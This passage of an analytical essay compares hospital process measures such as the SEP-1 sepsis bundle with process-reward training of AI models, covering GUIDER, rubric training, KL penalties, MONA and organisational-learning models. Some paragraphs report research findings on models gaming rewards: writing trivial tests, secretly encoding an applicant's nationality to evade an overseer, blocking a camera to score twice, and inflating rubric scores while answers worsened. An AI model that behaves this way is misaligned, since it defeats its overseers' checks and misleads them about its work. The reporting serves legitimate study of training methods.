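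*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) found 17 studies of the complete set of steps, all observational and none with a low risk of bias. Twelve compared patients who got the full set with patients who did not. Five of these found fewer deaths in at least some group, and seven found no difference. The other five studies compared periods before and after SEP-1. One found a benefit, but it had not accounted for deaths already falling. Ford and colleagues found no moderate- or high-level evidence that SEP-1 saves lives, and urged CMS to reconsider paying for it.

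Supporters rely most on one of those 17 studies. Townsend and colleagues matched Medicare patients who received all the required care with similar patients who did not, 245,740 people in total. The risk of death was 5.7 percentage points lower with full compliance. If compliance caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 18 patients treated.

But compliance is easier with some patients than with others. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes later work by Rhee's team, who read the full charts of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Patients whose care didn't comply were more often confused, without fever or in need of an urgent bedside procedure, and a third of them had come in mainly for something other than an infection. Before adjustment, compliance was associated with 40% lower odds of death. As the researchers adjusted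 for age, other illnesses, severity and the complexity of the case, the apparent benefit shrank and then disappeared. Billing codes and routine data leave out much of this complexity, so the 5.7 points are probably an overestimate. The final estimate from the 590 patients is compatible with anything from 39% lower odds of death to 91% higher, so it can't show that the true benefit is zero.

The flat death rate after 2015 doesn't refute the Medicare study either. Suppose SEP-1 raised full compliance by 10 percentage points (an invented figure) and full compliance lowers the risk of death by 5.7 points. Deaths among all sepsis patients would then fall by about 0.6 points. In one of the before-and-after studies in Ford and colleagues' review, covering 51,810 patients at 11 hospitals, the estimated change was 0.1 points, with a margin of about one point either way, so a real benefit of 0.6 points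 would fall within the margin. These studies do establish that the policy had no large effect, regardless of how the treatment affects the patients who receive it.

Sepsis Alliance's *A Decision on SEP-1* (2022) also argues that a standard process narrows gaps in care between races, incomes and regions, and keeps hospital managers thinking about sepsis. Sepsis Alliance (2025) welcomed new measures based on outcomes but wanted SEP-1 kept alongside them, because what happens in the first hours affects the outcome. Supporters' most encouraging precedent is New York State, where deaths fell after the state required sepsis protocols, and fell further than in similar states. But New York also ran education campaigns and published death rates, and its hospitals began reporting many more cases, some of them presumably milder.

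### The campaign to retire it

The Infectious Diseases Society of America asked for changes to SEP-1 in May 2020, mainly because the measure could push doctors to give powerful antibiotics to people without infections. NQF re-endorsed the measure on 21 December 2021, one day after Rhee and colleagues published their study of 114 hospitals. Six organisations appealed. In April 2022 the appeals board considered whether there were procedural errors or new evidence and upheld the endorsement 5–0, according to *SEP-1 measure saves lives, let's not debate!*, an MDedge article by supporters of the measure.

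CMS announced in August 2023 that it would tie hospitals' payments to their SEP-1 scores. Two months later, the infectious disease specialists and five other professional organisations called for CMS to retire the measure and score hospitals on outcomes instead. CMS went ahead, and scores from 2024 began to affect payments in the 2026 fiscal year (Quality Reporting Center, 2024).

At the end of 2026, SEP-1 is still in force. The rules CMS issued on July 31 list it for performance pay in every year through 2032, according to HFMA. CMS has also been adding outcome measures. Readmissions after sepsis will affect payments starting in fiscal year 2030. CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* lists a 2026 reporting period for a measure that compares the number of deaths at each hospital with the number expected for its mix of patients.

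### Whether scoring caused the delay

The intervals between contrary evidence and correction vary widely, and the longest one belongs to a guideline.

| Practice | Contrary evidence | What changed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beta-blockers before surgery | POISE, 2008 | European guideline, 2014 | 6 years |
| Tight blood sugar control in intensive care | NICE-SUGAR, March 2009 | Advice from diabetes organisations, 2009, and from the American College of Physicians, 2011 | 3 months; 2 years |
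| Antibiotics within four hours | Kanwar and colleagues, 2007 | Score relaxed in 2007, dropped in 2012 | Under a year; 5 years |
| HbA1c below 7%, United States | ACCORD, February 2008 | Score narrowed in the 2009 measures | About a year |
| HbA1c below 7%, Britain | ACCORD, February 2008 | Score tightened in 2009, relaxed in 2011 | 3 years |
| Central line in sepsis | ProCESS, March 2014 | Committee vote on the endorsed measure, by June 2014 | Under 3 months |

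Six rows are too few for statistics, and they are not a fair sample, since people write about measures that went wrong. But the practice that took longest to drop was starting beta-blockers before surgery, which the national hospital score did not reward. Guideline committees kept recommending it for six years, during which there was a fraud investigation. This suggests that scoring was not the main cause of delay, since the scored practices should then have lasted longest. The central line was dropped from the sepsis measure within months, but this is weak evidence about scoring, because CMS had not yet begun to score hospitals on that measure. The two HbA1c rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Both countries scored doctors on nearly the same threshold and had the same trial to learn from, yet one relaxed its score about two years before the other, so the difference must lie in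 how the authorities handled the evidence.

Clinicians are also slow to abandon practices that nobody scores. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) tracked blood sugar in more than 350,000 patients at 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Tight control spread steadily after the 2001 trial that favoured it. After NICE-SUGAR showed that it killed people, its use fell little or not at all. The looser national measure covered only heart surgery patients, so fear of a bad score can hardly explain this. Habit is a more likely reason, as are outdated standing orders and insulin charts.

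Scores also change what clinicians do less than is assumed in the argument for entrenchment. *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement* (Lindenauer, Remus and colleagues, 2007) compared 207 American hospitals that could earn bonuses for high scores with 406 that only published theirs. Over two years the bonuses added between 2.6 and 4.1 percentage points to adherence. If the prescribed step had been harmful, the bonuses would have exposed about three or four more patients in every hundred to it. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) followed the same scheme for six years and found no effect on deaths. *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2017) found that adherence at first rose no faster in the national scheme that SEP-1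 later joined than at hospitals outside it.

One reason may be that the sums are small. The four groups of measures in the national scheme count equally, and SEP-1 is one of six in the safety group, so it decides about a twenty-fourth of the 2% that CMS withholds, or roughly $83 per $100,000 of base payments. British family doctors had much more at stake. When their scheme stopped paying for 12 measures in 2014, recorded performance on all 12 fell within a year, as Minchin, Roland and colleagues found in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018). The falls were largest for measures such as health advice, which a doctor has to write down, and smaller for laboratory tests, which enter the record automatically, so some of what the payments had produced was evidently better record-keeping.

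These results weaken the premise that process grading makes people conform, at least for hospitals with this much money at stake. The premise holds better for steps that are easy to carry out, such as a lactate test, or that a hospital can meet by acting before the diagnosis is certain, such as giving antibiotics for pneumonia. It might also hold better for an agent whose whole reward is the score, since doctors also consider their patients, colleagues and professional conscience.

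Scoring can speed up a correction, because a central measure can be changed everywhere at once. CMS revises SEP-1 regularly. A 2023 edition of its manual let doctors give less than the standard 30 millilitres of fluid if they took certain measurements of heart function, and Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) announced training on another version in May. The intensive care units that kept on with tight blood sugar control had no central measure to change. But a central authority can spread an error just as quickly and widely, as the British scheme did when it tightened its HbA1c threshold after ACCORD.

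SEP-1 is the most likely example of entrenchment among these cases. Once a practice becomes a measure, it has a steward with a stake in it, scheduled reviews and an appeals procedure. Henry Ford Health Systems cited the measure's six or seven years under evaluation as a reason to keep the central line. CMS has already set the scoring periods for SEP-1 through the end of 2030. But the agency can drop a process measure when it has a substitute. The July 2026 rules replace two scores for preventing blood clots with one that counts the clots, and CMS may replace SEP-1 in the same way once the new sepsis measures have been shown to work. The central line, the only part of the sepsis protocol that large trials have clearly shown to be unnecessary, also stopped being compulsory before national scoring began. No trial has yet shown whether CMS is right to keep the fluid requirement and the antibiotic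 deadline.

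## How AI training rewards conformity to a procedure

When developers train a language model, the score is almost the only incentive, so process grading should produce more conformity in AI systems than it did in hospitals.

### From grading answers to grading steps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at the same problem and a grader scores each one. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while a process reward also scores the steps leading to it.

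Researchers first compared process feedback and outcome feedback closely on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with less labelling, but that sound reasoning required process feedback or something close to it. The paper generally recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. One-shot protective actions lack such a measure, so the recommendation for them would be process feedback.

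OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents the best-known follow-up, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues. People marked each step of many solutions as right or wrong, a second model learned to predict those marks, and the researchers used it to pick the best of many attempts at new problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision. OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, because the method encourages a model to follow "a human-approved process", but said nobody knew whether the results would carry over to other fields. A step in mathematics is right or wrong whatever the authorities think, so approval rarely differs from correctness there, but it can in medicine and network defence.

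Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* discusses a broader case for supervising process, made by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought. They wanted developers to split long tasks into steps that people can understand, and to supervise the reasoning at each step. This is clearly appealing for a project whose results will take ten years to arrive.

Step-by-step graders are usually models too, and they make mistakes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because even failed solutions in their training data consist mostly of correct steps. Models in training can also learn to avoid scrutiny. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes models that earned easy points by going carefully through the given conditions, then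 drew the wrong conclusion.

### Clinical guidelines as a training signal

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, train models directly on medical doctrine. They treat a guideline as a source of "decision flows", which are sequences of conditions and actions that lead to a clinical decision. For each patient case, the model writes its own flow and a final answer. Given a different prompt, the same model also writes four candidate flows, having learned to do so from reference flows that come from the guideline. The process reward, *R*<sub>proc</sub>, measures how many words the model's flow shares with these candidates, and gives more weight to candidates that cover more of the reference. The total reward in this method, called GUIDER, is

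*R* = *R*<sub>ans</sub> + *λ* · *R*<sub>ans</sub> · *R*<sub>proc</sub>

where *R*<sub>ans</sub> is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is 0.2. A wrong answer earns nothing, however closely the reasoning follows the guideline. A right answer earns 1, plus a bonus for reaching it by an approved route.

The training algorithm makes the bonus matter more than its small size suggests. It compares four attempts at each case and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When all four answers are right, only the process reward separates the attempts, and the value of *λ* nearly cancels out. On those cases, a *λ* of 0.02 would push the model towards the guideline almost as hard as 0.2. Dividing by the spread is a design choice. The chart-reading system in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* does so only when the spread is greater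 than 1, so small differences stay small.

GUIDER uses several candidate flows because more than one route can be valid. For example, the English and Brazilian guidelines on chest pain go through different steps but agree on when to use a sensitive blood test for heart damage. A reward for matching only the English steps would penalize a model that took the Brazilian ones. Following a guideline doesn't guarantee the right answer, since a valid flow may end in a diagnostic test when the question was about something else. The results for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, show how far following a guideline and answering correctly can diverge.

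| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then reward correct answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate answers and one reference flow | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reward both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model one approved flow per case raised adherence by 18 points and lowered accuracy by 14 points, compared with teaching it the answers alone. GUIDER avoided that loss. Adding a process reward afterwards raised adherence by only 0.3 points, so most of the conformity came from imitation. Bhatt and Zitnik explain that a reward can only reinforce flows the model already produces, and a model with little knowledge of the guidelines seldom produces good ones.

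A flow is valid if it agrees with the guideline, and the main benchmark was also built from guidelines, so requiring a correct answer doesn't independently test whether the guidelines are right. A cardiology version based on the 2025 US guideline would probably have given a score of zero to a model that withheld beta-blockers from a heart attack patient with normal heart function. Bhatt and Zitnik warn that a model trained to follow guidelines can produce fluent but outdated recommendations.

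Process rewards are easier to justify when the reference is known to be right. The chart-reading system earns points for identifying the type of chart, reconstructing the data behind it and following a reference line of reasoning. It was more accurate than other models of its size on six benchmarks, with the largest gains on unfamiliar kinds of data. Its users can also see which step went wrong.

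### Rubrics and written specifications

Developers also train models on documents they write themselves. *SpecAlign* (2026) makes the provider's written specification the main target of training, generates examples from the specification's rules, and presents quick updating as an advantage. Anthropic calls the constitution for its Claude models a crucial part of training, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to create training data and rank responses. The constitution has some fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but mostly explains reasons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

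Principles leave more room for justified deviation than rules do, but some of that room can disappear when someone turns the principles into a score. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used AI to derive a rubric from a constitution, write the test questions and grade the answers. Turning medical guidelines into adherence measures reduces discretion in much the same way.

*Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a system close to the hospital network example. Its network-defence agent has a basic reward that reflects the health of the whole network, which gives little information about any single action. The researchers asked a language model what to do about individual machines and converted its advice into extra rewards. After training, they discarded the language model and kept the agent. Extra rewards can speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best overall if an equal penalty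 for leaving a good state cancels the bonus for entering it. But *Ask the Expert* notes that cyber defence still relies heavily on rules of thumb, which carry no such guarantee. A plain bonus for isolating a machine at once could make immediate isolation the best-scoring policy even if checking first protected the network better.

Training a model on a rubric can make its answers worse even when the criteria are sound. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics whose points a judging model added up raised its rubric score on a health benchmark from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. AI judges applied both sets of criteria, but two of them also preferred the original model's answers when they saw no rubric.

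The loss came mainly from adding up points for separate criteria. Recognising an emergency can earn no more points than a reminder to stay hydrated, which is much easier to produce. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when all those in a group were met recovered about a third of the loss.

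Lactate tests rose similarly under the American sepsis measure, although that measure is already all-or-nothing. An authority that watched only the rubric score would have thought training had improved the model.

### The arithmetic of conformity

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts away from its starting point, so that training does not damage its other abilities. The penalty is *β* times a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that gives the best balance:

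trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/*β*)

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a model deviates from doctrine 5% of the time, and conforming earns 1 point more than deviating. The odds of a deviation start at 0.05/0.95, and training multiplies them by exp(−1/*β*). The deviation rate falls to about 0.7% when *β* is 0.5, and to about 1 in 420,000 when *β* is 0.1.

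In the hospital network example, a *β* of 0.5 would cut deviations from 50 a year to about seven, and uses of the better check from five to less than one. At 0.1, the network would average one deviation of any kind every 420 years. This would be an excellent result if the doctrine were right, but the reduction depends only on the grade, so training suppresses the better check by the same factor as the harmful improvisations.

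The formula and these figures apply only loosely to real training, because it stops before the optimum and many algorithms, including GUIDER's, rescale the rewards. A model also can't follow a guideline it doesn't know, which helps explain why GUIDER reached an adherence score of just 73.5 despite using a *β* of only 0.04.

The penalty also gives variety only limited protection. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes models towards a few outputs, and that the penalty opposes this pressure without removing its cause. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when *β* is small, models will concentrate on ever fewer of the valid outputs, even though the formula would keep them all in proportion. Some developers use no penalty. The medical rubric experiments had none by default,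 and adding a strong one restored answer quality only once it had stopped the model from learning.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a penalty no action's probability reaches zero if it started above zero. But the probability can still become so low that the action is unlikely to appear in training. GUIDER's training run had 10,466 examples with four attempts at each, or about 42,000 attempts. If deviations occur once in 420,000 attempts, a later run of that size would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing one. Even if the authority had by then decided to reward the deviation, there would usually be none to reward. Developers can get around this by showing the model examples of the new procedure or by starting again from an earlier version.

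### How this differs from paying people

Going from 95% conformity to 99.3%, as in the example with *β* at 0.5, is about as large a change as bonuses produced at American hospitals. But doctors and models can respond differently when the incentive gets stronger and they have good reason to deviate. A doctor who is sure that the guideline is wrong for a patient can accept a lower score. Suppose that in some unusual case the starting model would deviate 95% of the time. After training with *β* at 0.5, it would still deviate 72% of the time. With *β* at 0.1, which makes the incentive stronger, it would deviate about once in 1,200 such cases.

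There is some direct evidence that models are more rigid than people. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo et al., 2025) compared several companies' models with 303 people in situations where following a stated policy gave a silly result, such as refusing a purchase because it was one cent over a price limit. People often made an exception, especially when the violation was small, and the models rarely did. The experiment doesn't show which part of training made the models rigid, and newer models may behave differently. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) reports that DiSorbo's team largely fixed the rigidity by training models on people's explanations of their decisions.

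Copies of a model also share one policy. Doctors at a thousand hospitals trained in different places and have different habits, so at any time a few of them will probably be doing something unusual. If a thousand hospitals run the same guard system and it misjudges a case at one of them, it will usually misjudge the same case at the others. An update can correct every copy at once, just as CMS can change a hospital measure nationwide, but somebody first has to discover that the policy is wrong.

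### Approval by an overseer

Developers could reward actions that a competent overseer approves of, rather than actions that follow a fixed procedure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn a long plan that nobody understands. Under MONA, the agent gets credit only for the immediate reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. That estimate must not depend on what happened after the action.

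MONA worked in three simulated settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests, while the model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. In the second, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the wording of its summary, but MONA did not. In the third, a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera to score twice, MONA still worked when the overseer's estimates were quite inaccurate.

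Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on outcomes by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring its decision. The model went back to secretly including the applicant's nationality. This is a dilemma for anyone who worries about entrenchment, because outcomes could correct an overseer's mistaken beliefs, but rewarding them invites cheating. In the hospital network, an overseer who thinks delay is dangerous would give checking first a lower mark, and good results would not change that mark unless somebody studied them separately and persuaded the overseer. MONA allows for this, since approval can draw on whole research projects. It is also looser than a rulebook, because an overseer can approve a plan that no doctrine mentions.

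An AI trained with MONA is limited by what its overseer can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. Byrnes adds that MONA would also discourage actions whose main value is the information they produce, since that value is often hard to demonstrate in advance. Checking one more signal before isolating a network is an example. Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could achieve anything significant. That seems too pessimistic for work that experts can evaluate in advance, but the objection is strong where the experts are wrong.

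Rewarding an agent's steps as well as its final result has had mixed effects on originality and variety. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write research proposals through steps such as searching the literature and challenging an assumption. One version earned rewards only for the final proposal, while another also earned them for steps that opened a new direction or contributed to the result. AI judges compared the proposals with reference proposals based on funded projects. Adding the step rewards raised the agent's win rate on originality from 56% to 62%, but lowered its win rate on predicted citations from 30% to 26% and narrowed the range of approaches in its proposals. In a simpler agent that could not choose how boldly to carry out each step, the same rewards lowered the win rate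 on originality from 47% to 7%.

This process reward encouraged exploration, but the agent came to favour one kind of step, challenging assumptions, and its proposals became more alike. A conservative doctrine therefore can't explain the loss of variety. Grading by a fixed idea of originality may produce many examples of that one idea.

### Whether models repeat withdrawn advice

If AI training entrenched old doctrine, models might keep giving advice that the authorities had withdrawn. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, using 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the outdated advice 15% of the time, and the two other wrong answers combined only 3% of the time, so most of its wrong choices were outdated advice. One small model chose the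 outdated advice 27% of the time.

The models' accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer documents discuss recent advice. The models did much worse when asked what an older guideline had recommended, so they weren't simply repeating older advice.

Models follow a new guideline much more closely when they are given its text. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization had just changed its advice. GPT-4's recommendations agreed with the new guideline 51% of the time without the text and 91% of the time with it.

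Newer models still make mistakes when they are given the updated evidence. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the new evidence for each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%. Most failures seem to have been omissions or errors of detail. In Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, 41.5% of answers fell short, but only 5.9% kept outdated content. That share was 3.0% when the guideline had added a recommendation and 9.2% when it had restricted one to fewer patients, as the new evidence on beta-blockers would require. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence lowered the overall share to 4.3%.

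Models may also overstate how certain doctrine is. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the concern that they turn weak recommendations into firm advice. A doctor would then not see the rating of each recommendation's strength, which best predicts which recommendations will later be dropped.

None of these studies compares models trained with process rewards to models trained without them. The outdated answers most likely come from the text the models learned from. Doctors in intensive care units likewise kept using tight blood sugar control when no score required it.

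No published study appears to have followed a wrong safety doctrine through successive rounds of AI training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), the nearest work, is about grammar and finds that some wrong preferences appear early in a single training run and then persist. Researchers could test the question directly in a simulated network where isolating at once is the worse choice. They could reward one copy of a model for isolating and another only for results, then correct the rule and measure how much further training each copy needed to change. They would need to test both a fixed rubric and one that changes during training. They would also need to compare starting from the latest version of the model with starting from an earlier one, since using the earlier version could remove most of the effect.

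## Whether errors in doctrine are found through deviations

Training can make deviations from doctrine very rare. How much harm this does depends on whether people find errors in doctrine largely through deviations, which is the argument's third premise. The statistics behind that premise are sound, but they show only that someone has to try the alternative, not that it has to be an agent who breaks the rule.

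### What records of conformity leave out

Data have coverage if every action that people want to compare appears in them often enough to measure its effect. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, express this as a ratio between a new policy and the old policy that produced the records:

*C* = the largest value, over all situations *s* and actions *a*, of *d*<sub>new</sub>(*s*, *a*) / *d*<sub>old</sub>(*s*, *a*)

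Here *d* is the probability that a policy reaches situation *s* and takes action *a* there. A small *C* means good coverage. In the hospital network, the new policy would always check one more signal before isolating anything. *C* is 10 if the guard systems that produced the records made this check in 10% of incidents, 100 if they made it in 1%, and infinite if they never made it, however many records there are.

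Better analysis can't always make up for this. Jia and colleagues use a simple example with two actions to show that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of records proportional to *C*. Cutting deviations tenfold would then require about ten times as many records.

Conforming agents can still expose some errors. If failures under isolation rose from 4% to 12% within a year, the hospital would know that something had changed, even if no system had ever deviated. A chart review similarly cast doubt on the four-hour limit for pneumonia antibiotics. But such evidence shows only that a doctrine is working badly, not what would work better. If the doctrine was wrong from the start, even that evidence may be missing, because its failure rate has always looked normal.

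### How many deviations a comparison takes

Suppose the company that supplies the guard system collects records of 10,000 incidents a year from many hospitals, and programs the system to deviate from doctrine by checking first in a random 1% of them. There are so many conforming cases that the company knows their failure rate almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the failure rate of the deviations. To distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 4% by the usual standards for a trial, the company needs about 635 deviations. At 100 a year, collecting them takes more than six years.

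| Share of incidents in which the system checks first | Deviations needed | Time needed | Failures that checking first would have prevented meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 635 | 6 years 4 months | 1,260 |
| 10% | 690 | 8 months | 124 |
| 50% | 1,140 | 12 weeks | 23 |

The last column is the number of incidents in which the system still isolated at once, multiplied by the two percentage points that isolation adds to the failure rate. The slow comparison causes by far the most additional failures. If checking first had been the worse procedure, with a failure rate of 8%, the same numbers of deviations would have caused about 25, 28 and 46 additional failures. Deviating only occasionally is therefore a poor way to learn, even if the deviations are perfectly random.

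These figures also assume that every deviation takes the same form. In the earlier example, guard systems deviated in 5% of incidents but used the better check in only a tenth of those. At that rate, 10,000 incidents a year would include 50 uses of the better check, and the comparison would take nearly 13 years.

### Why voluntary deviations mislead

People rarely deviate at random. They do it when a case looks unusual, and unusual cases tend to turn out differently whatever anyone does.

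Suppose that one incident in ten is severe, and that isolating at once fails in 13% of severe incidents and 3% of the others. Checking first halves both rates. Averaged over all incidents, the failure rates are still 4% for isolating at once and 2% for checking first. Now suppose that human operators run the network and check first only in severe incidents, 100 times a year. Their records will show a failure rate of 6.5% when they checked first and 3.9% when they isolated at once. Checking first will look much worse even though it is the better procedure, and more years of records would make the hospital more confident in the wrong conclusion.

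The bias can also favour the deviation. If checking first made no difference, but operators tried it only in mild incidents, it would appear to fail in 3% of cases, compared with 4% for isolation. Studies that favoured the American sepsis measure probably had this problem, because the patients who received the full set of steps were also easier to treat.

Penalties probably make the records less accurate. An operator who loses marks for deviating has a reason to log the incident as an ordinary isolation, and managers are more likely to investigate a deviation that ended badly than one that ended well. The records would then make deviations look more dangerous than they are.

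An analyst can remove the bias by comparing severe incidents only with other severe incidents, provided that the records include whatever the operators were reacting to. Doctors seldom record their hunches in the chart, but an AI system's logs can hold every input and the probability with which the system chose each action. Even with such logs, if a system always checks first in severe incidents and never in mild ones, the analyst can't compare checking with not checking at either severity, so coverage is missing again.

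### Learning from results alone

If the doctrine may be wrong, developers could train on results instead of scoring steps. Jia and colleagues prove that the disadvantage of doing so is smaller than it seems, which weakens the usual objection that it is hard to tell from a result which of many steps was responsible.

Their method starts from records that give only the total reward for each case. It looks for a set of step rewards that add up to those totals as closely as possible, and then uses them as if someone had scored every step. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimated value of a policy is off by no more than a constant times

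*H*<sup>3/2</sup> × √(*C* · log(*M*/*δ*) / *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of records and *M* the number of possible reward models that the method chooses from. For a given accuracy, the number of records in this guarantee grows with the cube of the number of steps. Twice as many steps would require eight times as many records, which is a lot, but far less than exponential growth. Mathematicians call this a polynomial factor, and up to such factors, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores.

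*C* applies to single decisions, not whole sequences. Suppose that responding to an intrusion takes five decisions, and that the old system departed from doctrine at random 10% of the time at each one. A response that departs all five times appears once in 100,000 incidents. But if earlier choices don't affect what the system faces later, *C* is only 10, because each departure happens one time in ten.

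This result gives little reassurance to a developer who has already trained a system to conform, because the guarantee is worthless when *C* is infinite. It also doesn't support scoring steps against doctrine, because the theorem scores each step by its true value, whereas a score based on doctrine can be wrong. If it is wrong, more data would train the system to follow the wrong procedure more exactly.

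Language models may not benefit much either. If each fragment of text counts as an action, and the situation is all the text so far, the final situation contains the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues note that covering single decisions then means covering whole sequences, which brings back the exponential problem the theorem otherwise avoids.

They also show that developers can derive valid step scores from results by measuring how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same situation. This requires returning to the same situation and trying again, which is possible in a simulated network but not in a real emergency.

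### March's organisation that learns from its members

Coverage is one reason somebody has to try the alternative. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives another argument against conforming quickly, which applies even when the doctrine is better than what most people believe.

March simulated an organisation of 50 people in a world described by 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. At the start, every person has a random belief about each fact, either 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has a code, meaning its official beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything. In each period, a person who disagrees with the code on some fact adopts its view with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>. The code, in turn, changes to match the people who are right about more facts than it is. Where most of this better-informed group disagree with the code,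 it switches to their view with probability

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *k* is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5 and the majority is three, for example, the code switches 87.5% of the time.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is right, and nothing changes after that. Faster conformity brings this agreement sooner but leaves the organisation with less knowledge. The code can improve only by incorporating knowledge from people who disagree with it, and people who conform quickly come to agree with it before it has incorporated what they know. Final knowledge was by far the highest when the code changed quickly and people conformed slowly.

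At any given average speed of conformity, organisations that mixed fast and slow conformers ended up with more knowledge than those in which everybody conformed at the same speed. The slow conformers contributed most of the improvement, though it mostly benefited the fast ones. March points out that individuals have no obvious incentive to conform slowly, so an organisation that lets them choose may have too few slow conformers.

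New members can also supply the variety. When members conformed quickly, replacing a moderate share of them each period improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew overlapped less with the code. Turnover mattered even more when the world changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each period and no one was replaced, the code became more accurate for a while but ended up no more accurate than guessing. Replacing 10% of the members each period kept it moderately accurate. March adds that turnover would help less if the recruits' beliefs already matched the code. A new version of an AI model trained on the same doctrine is this kind of recruit.

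The model's *p*<sub>1</sub> is an imperfect measure of the strength of process grading, because the model leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out whom to copy. *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011) explains that the organisation in the model cannot tell which beliefs are true but can identify who knows most overall. With one-shot protective actions, a real organisation can't do even that, because each operator handles too few incidents to reveal a failure rate. If the organisation doesn't know whom to copy, slow conformity preserves bad ideas as well as good ones.

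March's code also changes in response to what people believe, while grading acts on what they do. A nurse can give the full dose, as the rule requires, and still tell the drug committee that it seems too high. Nobody in the simulation can run experiments, though experiments would let the organisation improve even without dissenters. March's model is therefore a better argument against making people believe a doctrine than against making them follow it. That distinction may not hold for language models, since training that changes what a language model does can also change the opinions it gives when asked.

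### Scientists who settle too early

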